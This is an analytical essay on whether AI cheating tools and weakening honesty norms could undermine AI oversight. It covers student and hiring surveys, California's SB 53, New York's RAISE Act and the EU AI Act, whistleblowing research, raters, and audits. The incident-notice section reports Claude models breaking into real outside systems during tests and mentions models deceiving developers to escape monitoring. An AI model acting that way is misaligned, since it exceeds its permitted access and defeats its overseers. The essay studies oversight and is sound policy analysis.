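Nineteen volunteers can't show how common the feeling is. *LLM Use, Cheating, and Academic Integrity in Software Engineering Education* (de Souza Santos, Destefanis and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 116 software engineering students, but it can't show how many students cheat because it aimed to recruit people with experience of breaking the rules. "Perception that many peers were doing the same" was one of eight reasons students could tick for their decision. The main findings emphasise other causes, such as time pressure and unclear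 guidance. Students cheated less often in quizzes and exams than in programming assignments, and they more consistently recognised cheating in quizzes and exams as a violation.

That last result fits the idea that the meaning of cheating has become less clear in borderline cases while the basic norm against it survives. A student can be unsure whether AI may debug her homework and still be sure that it may not sit her exam. If safety engineers make the same distinction, vague rules about how to write a test report would be more dangerous than a general decline in their morals. A clear rule against leaving out failed tests would then protect against this with little effort.

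### What instructors believe

Many university teachers think the norm against cheating has already disappeared. For *Understanding Students' Rationales for AI-Mediated Cheating*, Mohammadi, Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) collected 2.01 million posts and comments from r/Professors, an online forum for university instructors. They read and coded 1,000 of them, drawn in random samples. Two of the four main themes were that students now see AI cheating as common, low-risk and socially acceptable, and that they misunderstand what counts as their own work.

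This evidence reflects the views of some instructors, probably the unhappier ones. The researchers searched for words such as "cheating" and "plagiarism", and teachers whose students hadn't cheated would have little reason to post. Instructors also can't tell from a suspicious essay what the student believes about cheating. A student who denies everything when accused might consider cheating acceptable, or might know it isn't and fear the penalty.

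Instructors' belief can still change the norm, because they make the rules. Princeton University recently ended a 133-year ban on supervising exams, citing growing concern about cheating and the spread of AI. Sarat quotes Charlie McLaughlin, a student at Oberlin College, who objected to a similar change there but wondered whether students had earned the college's trust: "Maybe, we don't deserve that trust." Supervision makes cheating harder, and when a college announces it, honest students learn that the college thinks many of their classmates cheat. The evidence from ALEKS suggests that the first effect is large, but the size of the second is unknown.

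We also have a more general reason to distrust the feeling that people have become less honest. *The illusion of moral decline* (Mastroianni and Gilbert, 2023) found that people in at least 60 countries believe morality is declining, and have believed so for at least 70 years. But in surveys over the years, people's ratings of their contemporaries' morality did not fall. Mastroianni and Gilbert suggest that bad behaviour attracts more attention than good behaviour, while bad memories fade faster than good ones, so the present looks worse than the past even when nothing has changed.

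Their finding shows that a widespread sense of moral decline is poor evidence of a real one, since people would probably report a decline even if there were none. The same caution applies to worries that AI advertisements are corrupting young people. But the finding doesn't show that honesty never declines. They studied broad judgements of how kind or moral people are, and a narrow norm, such as writing one's own essays, could weaken while those judgements stay flat.

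### Job interviews

There is much less evidence outside education. No survey with a published method seems to have tracked hidden AI help in job interviews from before ChatGPT to the present. Percentages from companies that sell interview software or cheating detection need particular care, because those companies gain customers when employers are alarmed. The number of interviews that a program flags as suspicious also depends on how often the program is wrong, so it can't be treated as the number of people who cheated.

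Surveys of recruiters have the same weakness as posts by professors, because recruiters can't report cheating they didn't notice. Applicants who are asked directly have a reason to lie, especially if the company asking might hire them. A list experiment run by an outside researcher would work well here, and repeating it each year would show whether the rate of cheating was rising. It would need tens of thousands of applicants to detect a change of two or three percentage points.

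### Separating advertising from ChatGPT

None of these surveys isolates the effect of marketing. The 2023 Stanford data, the follow-up at six schools and the *Science* study could not have done so because they predate Cluely's launch in April 2025, so their stable or modest figures offer no reassurance about the effect of later advertising. The last Challenge Success round, the Pew survey and the latest British poll came after the launch, but their reported results don't compare people who had seen such advertisements with people who had not.

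Among British students, the share who put AI text directly into their work rose by five points between the 2024 and 2025 surveys, and by four points in the year that included Cluely's launch. There is no sign that the rise sped up. On ALEKS, students began to spend less time on word problems soon after ChatGPT's release, more than two years before Cluely's "cheat on everything" slogan. A free and capable chatbot is probably enough to explain most of the change in coursework. Advertising may have added something, but its effect would be hard to detect with a simple before-and-after comparison while the models keep improving.

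Advertisers may have better data. Student marketing often runs campus by campus, and if a company reached some universities months before others, the rollout would resemble an experiment. Researchers could compare how unsupervised scores, or answers to a list experiment, changed at universities the campaign reached early and late. They would need to know why the company picked the early ones, since it may have started where students were already most interested in cheating.

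## What AI oversight asks people to report

Engineers and managers at a few large companies write most of the reports that AI oversight uses, with help from contractors who test models and workers who rate the models' answers. The students and job applicants in these surveys don't write them. Several laws and one voluntary agreement set out what the companies should disclose, and the details show where one person's lie or silence could mislead everybody else.

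### A company's account of its own tests

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It lets AI companies design their own safety practices but requires them to publish evidence about those practices. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes this approach as trusting the companies, which hold much of the expertise, while giving government the power to check their claims. The law has inspired similar ones in New York and Illinois.

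California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its requirements apply to those with yearly revenue above $500 million (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025, text reproduced in the AGORA database). These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law defines these as certain risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. With each new frontier model, large developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

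Few outsiders see the tests behind these summaries. Suppose an engineer runs a test ten times, gets two alarming results and writes up only the other eight. Her manager shortens the write-up, and a lawyer copies a sentence from it into the public report. SB 53 forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The manager and the lawyer may both meet that standard. A court might still hold the company responsible for what the engineer knew, but only if someone discovered the missing results.

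The exemption was a late change to the bill. A California Assembly analysis lists it alongside a cut in the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million. For a company with revenue above $500 million, one maximum penalty is less than 0.2% of a year's revenue. That is cheap if telling the truth would delay an important product, though lying could also lead to lawsuits and lost customers that cost the company much more. The company would pay the penalty, so the engineer has more to fear from her employer than from the state.

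New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act's heaviest obligations fall on large developers, which must publish a risk framework and follow it. Amendments signed in March 2026 brought the law closer to California's and gave the state's Department of Financial Services the power to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

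Both state laws could be short-lived. A draft Senate bill from September 2026 would override state AI laws and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

### Notice of serious incidents

Companies know when their next model report is due, but an incident report depends on somebody noticing a problem and passing it on. The main rules differ in how quickly companies must report incidents and in what they risk if they don't.

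| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | "Without undue delay" |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases | State government | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
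| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* contrasts New York's deadline with California's. New York fines companies for missing reports and false statements, according to the December 2025 news story *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*. The European duties and fines come from Articles 55 and 101 of the AI Act as the EU adopted it in 2024. The European fines also cover incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. For a company with €10 billion in turnover, a 3% fine is €300 million, so lying to European regulators could cost far more than lying to Californian ones.

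Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports that New York also requires companies to report incidents they reasonably believe have occurred, whereas California requires a report only when an incident has definitely taken place. A Californian company or manager who suspects a problem therefore has some reason not to investigate it closely.

California's definition of an incident leaves out most near misses. Late amendments limited some categories to events that cause harm, so losing control of a model counts only if someone dies or is injured. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring can count without any injury, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke such behaviour and shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The company makes that judgement first, probably relying on the staff who saw what happened.

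Some companies disclose more than this. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged the models' behaviour reckless and misaligned but found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. A break-in like this doesn't seem to meet California's definition unless it injures someone, does enormous damage or involves deceiving the developer.

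The disclosures show that a company will sometimes publish embarrassing findings about its own product, but not how many incidents companies have kept to themselves. Official figures will have the same problem. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised yearly summary of the incidents it has reviewed, and a low number could mean either that little went wrong or that people left incidents unreported.

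### Disclosures by employees

If a company hides a bad result, an employee may be the only person who can reveal it. SB 53 forbids retaliation against "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They are protected if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company is breaking the law or creating a specific and substantial danger through catastrophic risk, even if they turn out to be mistaken. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but credits it with protecting internal reports and making companies post notices of employees' rights.

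Much of the criticism is about whom the law leaves out. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments that narrowed eligibility, and the Assembly analysis confirms that one of them removed contractors. That is a large gap because, as LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out, AI companies often use contractors for safety evaluations and red-teaming (trying to make a model misbehave). If an employee and a contractor both saw a model fail a safety test, the law would protect only the employee. It might not protect an engineer on an unrelated team who stumbled on the result, even if the company employed them.

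New York lawmakers dropped whistleblower protections from the final RAISE Act, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. But LawAI considers New York's protections broader than California's in two respects, since California's cover only employees, and only when they disclose violations of the law. A contractor may therefore be safer in New York, even though its AI law offers her nothing. (SB 53 partly closes the second gap by protecting warnings about catastrophic risk.)

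European law covers more people. Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's 2019 whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act. The directive protects contractors, former staff and even job applicants, and lets them report to an authority without telling the employer first. It also requires member states to penalise people who knowingly report false information. In November 2025, the EU's AI Office opened a confidential channel for reporting breaches of the Act.

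The United States has no equivalent federal law. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a Senate bill introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. In August 2026, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch were still urging Congress to widen the existing proposals (*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). One of their examples is Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked nearly $2 million in equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind then signed an open letter complaining that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were still legal.

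Retaliation is also hard to prove. Sayidali and colleagues describe an OpenAI safety executive who lost her job in January 2026, within weeks of objecting to a product launch. OpenAI said the two were unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a colleague, which she denies. Whichever account is right, other employees could reasonably conclude that objecting is risky.

Companies also have their own reporting policies. Anthropic's 2024 Responsible Scaling Policy promised staff an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy to the officer in charge of it, or to the board if the complaint was about that officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements in ways that would discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. This second promise matters most to former employees, who have little use for an internal channel. OpenAI published a Raising Concerns Policy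 the same year, after the dispute over Kokotajlo's equity. It sets out employees' right to make legally protected disclosures.

An honest warning can fail if nobody acts on it. In *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, Duball cites a New York Times report that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about the cybersecurity of its models months before the AI platform Hugging Face was hacked. According to company emails seen by the newspaper, executives had pushed for faster testing, and suitable security checks did not follow. The staff told the truth, so a stronger norm of honesty among them would not have helped.

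Resigning publicly can have more effect than making a formal report. LaCasse reports in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that an Anthropic researcher's resignation was a large part of why senators from both parties negotiated an AI safety bill in September 2026. From January 2027, California's Attorney General must publish anonymised information each year about reports that covered employees make through official channels. That information won't cover warnings that employees gave only to their managers or to journalists.

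### Raters who pass the work to a chatbot

AI oversight also depends on raters, whom developers pay to judge AI answers, often by choosing the better of two replies to the same question. Developers use these choices to train models towards the replies people prefer, and to test whether a new version is better than the old one. SB 53 doesn't require a transparency report to describe how the raters worked.

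A rater paid by the task to choose the better of two replies can save time by pasting both into a chatbot and submitting its choice as her own. A free chatbot is enough, though a tool that hides AI use would make her harder to catch. Cheating tools could therefore damage oversight in this way even if they don't lead raters to believe that cheating is normal or that anyone approves of it.

It is unclear how many raters do this. In a related setting, Zhang, Xu and Alvero reported in *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (2025) that 34% of participants recruited through an online research platform admitted using AI to help answer open-ended questions. Raters may be less tempted, because choosing between two replies takes less effort than writing an answer, but they do it all day. The 34% figure may also be too low, since some participants may not have admitted using AI.

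Cheating can do more harm than the share of raters who cheat suggests, because chatbots tend to repeat their mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three raters check a reply that contains a dangerous error. If each honest rater has an 80% chance of spotting it, independently of the others, three honest raters would all miss it 0.8% of the time. Now suppose each rater has a 30% chance of secretly using the same chatbot, which misses this kind of error 80% of the time and gives everyone the same verdict. All three raters would then miss the error about 7% of the time, more than eight times as often.

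The usual quality checks might not reveal that raters are consulting chatbots. Companies often treat agreement between raters as a sign of careful work, but raters who consult the same chatbot will also agree closely. A better check would include some replies with errors that people usually notice but popular chatbots usually miss, though these replies would need updating as chatbots improve.

Developers also openly use AI to grade AI. This is less dangerous than raters using it secretly, because developers know which judgements came from a machine and can test its weaknesses. A company that permits AI help and asks raters to record it might therefore get better data than one that bans it, since raters would have less reason to hide their AI use.

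### People who cheated in their interviews

Cheating products could also weaken oversight through hiring, even if norms don't change. If hidden help gets applicants through interviews, companies will hire more people who are willing to cheat, and some of them may later write safety reports. This is an inference, since no study appears to have followed people who used cheating tools in interviews into their later jobs.

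Suppose that 20% of applicants cheat, and that 60% of cheaters pass the interview but only 30% of honest applicants do. One third of those who pass will have cheated. Suppose also that 10% of cheaters would one day falsify a safety report, compared with 5% of honest applicants. If the company hired from both groups in proportion to their numbers, 6% of its staff would one day falsify a report. If it hires from those who pass the interview, about 6.7% would.

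So even if cheats were twice as likely to falsify reports, the average rate of falsification would rise by less than a percentage point. Their dishonesty could matter more if a few of them reached important positions or influenced their colleagues, as the financial advisers with records of misconduct seem to have done. Even cheats who are honest at work could report a test result wrongly, because someone who couldn't answer the interview questions alone may also misunderstand the result.

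Supervised interviews would catch much of the cheating in hiring, so it is probably easier to prevent than cheating by raters, who often work from home.

### Audits, records and penalties

One could object that good oversight should not need honest people. Banks don't rely on their cashiers' honour, and a company could likewise have software log every safety test run automatically. The engineer who got two alarming results could then no longer just leave them out of her write-up. She would also have to alter the log, which takes more effort, is harder to excuse and may leave traces. Germer (2026) argues similarly in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification.

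American policy has moved only partly in this direction. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to another California Assembly analysis, but the enacted law only requires large developers to describe how they use outside assessors. New York dropped its audit requirement too. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, proposes both audits and transparency reports.

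For now, the main national commitment to audits is a voluntary accord that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX reached with the White House in September 2026. The companies agreed on dates for it in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

- By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical safety controls.
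- By 31 January 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditors have no deadline. President Trump called the accord "morally binding", and Duball notes that the White House announced no way to enforce it. A company that misled its auditor would therefore face no penalty under the accord, though it might under laws such as those against misleading investors.

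The accord also doesn't settle who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that a company could hire a firm to check controls that the firm helped design, or could limit the audit to subjects where the company expects to do well. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and would benefit from stricter standards, but the objection is sound. Auditors of frontier AI also face a difficulty that bank auditors don't, because AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them, according to Krywko in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*.

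Even a well-qualified auditor depends on insiders. Suppose three of a company's 200 test records are falsified, and an auditor who can recognise a false record checks 20 at random. The auditor has about a 27% chance of picking at least one of the three. An employee who tells the auditor where to look can raise that to nearly 100%. If the staff left a failed test out of the records, the auditor would not find it even by checking all 200.

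Professional evaluators seem to agree that they need more than documents. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 researchers and others asked AI companies to give outside evaluators the same access as highly privileged employees. They also asked for protection from retaliation and for "candid and direct one-on-one communication with relevant staff". This access would let evaluators check much of what staff tell them, but arranging a conversation doesn't ensure that staff will be candid.

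Audits and honesty therefore support each other more than they compete. Automatic records make lies easier to expose, which protects oversight against a modest decline in honesty. They help least with things that no log can record, such as which tests the team decided not to run, or whether the engineers privately think a model is unsafe. An auditor has to ask someone about these, and whether that person answers truthfully will depend on both her own standards and what she expects to happen to her afterwards.

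## Studies of why people report wrongdoing

An engineer who used hidden help in her job interview may still report a failed safety test, even if a colleague who has never cheated keeps quiet about it. Lying in an interview benefits the liar, while reporting wrongdoing usually harms the person who does it, so the two could depend on quite different motives. If general honesty has little influence on who reports wrongdoing, cheating tools could do a lot of damage elsewhere without discouraging people from reporting it.

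### Intentions and actions

In many studies, researchers describe a case of wrongdoing and ask people whether they would report it. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples, covering 18,781 people. Traits of the person, the workplace and the wrongdoing were all more closely related to whether people said they would report wrongdoing than to whether they had reported it.

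People also overestimate their willingness to report wrongdoing. Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019), in *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, cite a 2012 experiment in which only 9.4% of participants blew the whistle when they had the chance. But Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, criticizes researchers for repeating that intentions don't predict real whistleblowing when hardly anyone has tested this since 2005. Either way, if users of cheating tools said in a survey that they would not report a danger at work, that would be weak evidence that they would stay silent.

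### Fairness against loyalty

Someone who stays silent about wrongdoing may be acting out of loyalty, which is a moral value. In *The whistleblower's dilemma and the fairness–loyalty tradeoff*, Waytz, Dungan and Young (2013) argue that reporting a colleague is fair but can feel disloyal, and that the decision depends on whether a person puts fairness or loyalty first.

In the first study, 83 people answered questions about fairness and loyalty, then rated how likely they would be to report seven offences, from taking $1 out of a tip jar to a fatal stabbing. The correlation between preferring fairness to loyalty and being willing to report was 0.28, so the preference accounted for about 8% of the variation in willingness. For cheating in a college exam, the correlation was 0.26.

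In two experiments intended to change the preference, participants wrote short essays on why it is more important to be just than loyal, or the reverse, then rated their willingness to report the same offences on a seven-point scale. Willingness averaged 4.98 after the fairness essays and 4.47 after the loyalty essays in the first experiment (142 people), and 4.67 and 4.30 in the second (151 people). In the first, the essays clearly affected willingness to report a relative (4.44 against 3.56) but barely affected willingness to report a stranger (5.48 against 5.37). If that pattern is real, loyalty affects reporting most in close teams.

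In another study, 135 people recalled a real occasion when they had or hadn't reported someone they knew. Those who had reported the person rated the influence of fairness at 8.0 out of 10 and loyalty at 4.7. Those who had stayed silent rated fairness at 4.5 and loyalty at 7.6. But people may choose the more flattering reason afterwards.

The last experiment gave 157 online workers a chance to report somebody. Each wrote about the importance of either fairness or loyalty among their fellow workers, then saw a sloppy piece of work supposedly done by the previous participant. The workers were then asked, at no risk to themselves, whether that person had broken the rules and should be blocked from future studies. The fairness group averaged 4.36 out of 7 and the loyalty group 3.72.

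These experiments deserve some caution. Recalling the Ten Commandments, another brief moral prompt, also seemed to work at first, but the effect did not replicate when 25 laboratories tested it. The samples here were small, and two of the three results only just reached statistical significance. No control group went without writing an essay, so it is unclear whether writing about fairness encouraged reporting or writing about loyalty discouraged it. Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran had earlier found, to their surprise, that people closer to the wrongdoer were more inclined to report.

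If loyalty is what keeps people quiet, a slogan like "cheat on everything" is aimed at a different value. It might even make people less loyal to their employers and so more willing to expose them, though nobody seems to have tested this. Loyalty can also lead people to speak up. Van Houwlingen, Bobocel and Okimoto (2025) argue that whistleblowers often choose between loyalties, and that reminding employees of the wider groups they belong to may make reporting easier.

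### Federal employees who had seen wrongdoing

Dungan and colleagues used a 2010 government survey to study real decisions about reporting wrongdoing. Of the 42,020 US federal employees who responded, 3,770 said they had personally seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity at their agency in the past year. Of those the researchers could classify, 1,764 (about 57%) had told someone able to act on it and 1,312 had told nobody. Only about 5% of those who reported it had gone outside their agency without also telling someone inside.

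The researchers grouped the survey's questions into 14 factors and tested how well each predicted reporting when the others stayed the same.

| One point higher on | Change in the odds of reporting |
|---|---|
| Concern for people outside one's own group | +32% |
| Understanding of the bodies that handle reports | +16% |
| Belief that the organisation is fair | +13% |
| Worry about seeming disloyal or harming colleagues or the agency | −12% |
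| Importance placed on anonymity and protection | −15% |
| Doubts about the evidence or the seriousness of the act | −17% |
| Fear of reprisal | No clear change |

The scales had four or five points, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Someone with a 57% chance of reporting would have about a 64% chance if they scored one point higher on concern for others.

Fear of reprisal predicted whether these employees said they would report wrongdoing in future, but not whether they had reported it in the past year. Retaliation may still matter, because the analysis controlled for how much people valued protection, which probably captures some of the same fear. The measure of loyalty also included worry about one's relationship with co-workers, which is partly self-protection. The link between loyalty and reporting became uncertain once the researchers controlled for how frequent and costly the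 wrongdoing was.

The employees described their values after deciding whether to report, so some may have adjusted their answers to fit that decision. To avoid this, Dungan and colleagues asked 150 other American workers about their values before mentioning whistleblowing. Concern for others and loyalty were again the strongest predictors, though this study measured only what people said they would do. The workers ranked those two factors ninth and eleventh of the 14 in importance, well below protection from reprisal, so people seem to underrate how much moral concerns matter.

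None of the 14 factors measured honesty, however. The survey measured concern for others with questions such as whether making a difference in society mattered more to people than personal achievement. Someone could sincerely agree and still use hidden help in an interview. Even if cheating tools reduced this concern by a quarter of a point across the whole workforce, and its link to reporting were entirely causal, the reporting rate would fall only from about 57% to 56%. The survey also mostly concerned waste. Only 4% of the wrongdoing involved a danger to public health or safety, which is what a whistleblower at an AI company would be most likely to report.

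### Money and the price of reporting

Money seems to have a larger effect. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) used about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, auditors 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (the US financial regulator) 7%.

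Under the US False Claims Act, people who reveal fraud against the government can receive 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. Such rewards are most likely in health care, where the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care and 14% of those in other industries. The successful claimants in the sample collected an average of $46.7 million each.

The reward is a likelier explanation for the gap than honesty, since people in health care are unlikely to be three times as honest as everyone else. The gap remained when the researchers allowed for other differences between industries. But their data include only frauds that came to light. If health-care fraud is unusually hard for outsiders to spot, employees would expose a larger share of the known cases there even if they were no more willing to report fraud than employees elsewhere.

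Of the employees who gave their names, 82% also said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties for reporting. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed unnamed. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that the whistleblower protections Congress passed in 2002 had any effect, although their data covered only the first two years. When new standards gave auditors more responsibility for finding fraud, the share of cases that auditors exposed rose from 6% to 24%. Protecting people who speak up may therefore achieve less than paying them or making reporting part of their job.

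The average financial loss may be smaller than those stories suggest. *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* found that whistleblowers' annual income was 7.3% to 8.6% lower, or about $5,500 to $6,500, in the years after they filed a lawsuit. Rank-and-file employees bore most of the loss, and middle and senior managers did not seem to lose much. An engineer with valuable shares in an AI company could lose far more.

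### Rewards and public approval in the laboratory

*Motivating Whistleblowers* (Butler, Serra and Spagnolo, 2017) describes an experiment in which 324 students played managers, employees or members of the public. A manager could enrich the firm by breaking the law, which cost each of six members of the public $1. Employees shared the profit, but they could commit to reporting the manager if he broke the law, at a cost to themselves of $2.50. The manager would then pay a $7 fine.

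Some employees could get a $5 reward for reporting. Some knew that the public could send a smiling or frowning face to anyone who reported. The public knew about the harm in half of the conditions.

| | Share who would report if the public could not respond | Share who would report if the public could send faces |
|---|---|---|
| Public unaware of harm, no reward | 21% | 6% |
| Public unaware of harm, reward | 61% | 31% |
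| Public aware of harm, no reward | 25% | 22% |
| Public aware of harm, reward | 19% | 55% |

Rewards usually increased reporting by a lot, and there was no sign that they weakened people's desire for public approval. Employees reported less when people who didn't know about the harm could judge them. When offered a reward, they reported more if the people judging them knew about the harm. The 144 employees were split across eight conditions, with about 18 in each, so the individual percentages are very imprecise. The 19% in the last row, where a reward had no effect, could be due to chance.

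Butler and colleagues suggest shielding whistleblowers from publicity when the public can't easily see the harm. Many AI risks are hard to see in this way, since a failed safety test has usually hurt nobody yet. An engineer who reveals a failed test may expect people to see her as a snitch.

### Groups that shut out people who report

Colleagues' approval may matter more than the public's, because colleagues decide whom to work with. Reuben and Stephenson (2012), in *Nobody likes a rat*, had 192 students play nine rounds in groups of two or three. In each round, players received a random sum of up to $2, stated how much they had received, and earned whatever they stated. The others could see both sums. If anyone reported the group, every member who had lied lost three times the amount of their lie. Players earned nothing for reporting, and a lie did not reduce the other players' earnings.

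After every third round, some players had to leave their groups and join new ones. In half of the games, a computer placed them at random. In the other half, they needed the unanimous approval of a group's members, who could see whether they had reported anyone.

| | Random placement | Members choose |
|---|---|---|
| Players who lied in a typical round | 35% | 53% |
| Players who reported when they saw a lie | 32% | 17% |
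| Lies that led to a penalty | 56% | 24% |

When people were placed in groups at random, enough of them reported lies to make lying unprofitable. When members could choose who joined, they voted against 70% of the applicants who had reported someone, compared with 48% of those who hadn't. Even members who had never lied were more likely to reject someone who had reported. Reuben and Stephenson suggest that honest players knew they might be tempted later, or that they disliked people who seemed self-righteous. Members preferred applicants with suspiciously high earnings to those with ordinary earnings. In the later rounds, about a fifth of the groups that could choose their members consisted entirely of people who lied every time, compared with the 4% expected if individual liars had been sorted by chance.

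This is the most worrying result for anyone who thinks cheating tools might affect oversight. Technology companies often let future colleagues interview applicants. If hidden help from these tools brings more people with something to hide into a team, those people have a reason to reject applicants who seem likely to report them, and the honest members may go along. But in the game, members knew exactly who had reported, which interviewers rarely know, and at most a few dollars were at stake.

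Some evidence suggests that people are influenced by what they think others do when deciding whether to report. In *Whistleblowing and competition*, Ioannidis (2025) adapted the game by Butler and colleagues and asked participants how common and how appropriate they thought reporting was. Participants' behaviour was more closely related to their beliefs about what others did than to their moral judgements. This suggests that descriptive norms (what people do) matter more than injunctive norms (what people approve of), although people who stay silent may assume that others would too. Reporting was lower when firms competed for revenue, as AI companies do, but the difference could be due to chance.

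The evidence from real workplaces is less clear. Federal employees who thought their organisation was fair were somewhat more likely to report wrongdoing, and more likely to do so internally. Cadets in Carrell and colleagues' study also reported more at the academies with less cheating. In both cases, an organisation that responds well to reports could be causing the good behaviour as well as benefiting from it. People may learn not to report wrongdoing while still at school. In *Don't be a rat*, Waltzer, Cox and colleagues studied what they call a taboo against reporting cheating by asking adolescents and young adults about a recent time they saw a classmate cheat.

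### Misconduct that creeps up

People can't report what they don't notice. In *When Misconduct Goes Unnoticed* (2009), Gino and Bazerman had participants act as auditors who approved or rejected other people's estimates of the money in a jar. Participants were more likely to accept inflated estimates if the inflation grew gradually than if it came all at once. If the same were true of safety work, even honest staff might not notice a standard slipping a little with every release.

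The finding no longer has much support. In the record kept by Many Co-Authors, Max Bazerman says Gino collected the data for all four studies and he never had the raw data. He later took part in a direct replication of one representative study, which did not confirm the original result. He writes that he has "lost faith in the paper's claims" and no longer stands by them. The record contains no allegation that anyone fabricated these data, but the failed replication and missing data leave little reason to rely on the paper. Gradual erosion may still happen, but showing it would take new evidence.

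### What held people back at AI companies

In the 2024 dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, the contract discouraged departing staff from speaking out by putting equity at risk, including Daniel Kokotajlo's. Unlike health-care whistleblowers, who could earn money by speaking, these staff could lose it. Someone who signed was not necessarily dishonest, and a stronger norm of honesty would have had to outweigh the loss of a very large sum.

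The "right to warn" open letter that followed was mainly about gaps in whistleblower law. Such gaps can create doubts like those that made federal employees less likely to report, because an engineer who can't tell whether a danger counts as wrongdoing has a reason to wait. Fear also played a part, as six of the 13 signers were anonymous, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

The later cases are less useful for studying why people stay silent, because the OpenAI safety executive who lost her job and the staff who warned about cybersecurity had all spoken up.

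Loyalty is hard to see from outside. It could be unusually strong at a company whose staff believe its success is good for the world, because they may think protecting the company also protects the public. But van Houwlingen and colleagues' argument suggests that loyalty to such a company could also be weaker, if staff feel they owe more to the public than to their employer.

These cases suggest that contracts, unclear law and fear of retaliation matter a great deal, but the cases are a biased sample because employees who saw a problem and didn't care leave no public record. A survey modelled on the federal one would help if an outside body ran it and asked people whether they had seen a danger before asking what they did about it.

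### Whether a person who cheats would also stay silent

The game by Reuben and Stephenson recorded lying and reporting in the same people. When players were placed in groups at random, 20% never lied and 28% never reported anyone, so at least 52% did both at some point. When group members could choose whom to admit, 19% never lied and 53% never reported anyone, so at least 28% did both. For many of these players, lying for gain therefore didn't rule out reporting lies.

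Participants seldom lied and reported their group in the same round, because a liar who reported the group would also have to pay the penalty. Honesty campaigns can't solve this problem. An engineer who cheated in her interview, or used a chatbot for work she should have done herself, may keep quiet about a colleague's false report because an investigation could expose her too. A company could reduce the problem by promising not to punish minor misconduct that comes to light when someone reports a serious danger.

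Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Among the military cadets, earlier cheating was associated with more tolerance of cheating but not with less reporting. But Ioannidis cites a 2016 experiment by Bartuli and colleagues in which people who scored higher on Honesty-Humility, a personality trait that includes sincerity and fairness, were more likely to blow the whistle. So honest people may well be more willing to report wrongdoing, but the experiment measured a trait they already had rather than a change caused by an advertisement.

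The effect of a small loss of honesty also depends on how many people know about the danger. Suppose ten employees know that the company has hidden a failed test, and each has a 10% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. The chance that at least one reports it is 65%. If weaker honesty cut each person's chance to 8%, the chance of at least one report would fall to 57%. A contract that silenced all ten would cut it to zero, and keeping everyone likely to report off the team might do the same. Whistleblowing can expose a false safety report even if only one person speaks up. The written report itself is more fragile in this respect, because a single contributor can falsify it.
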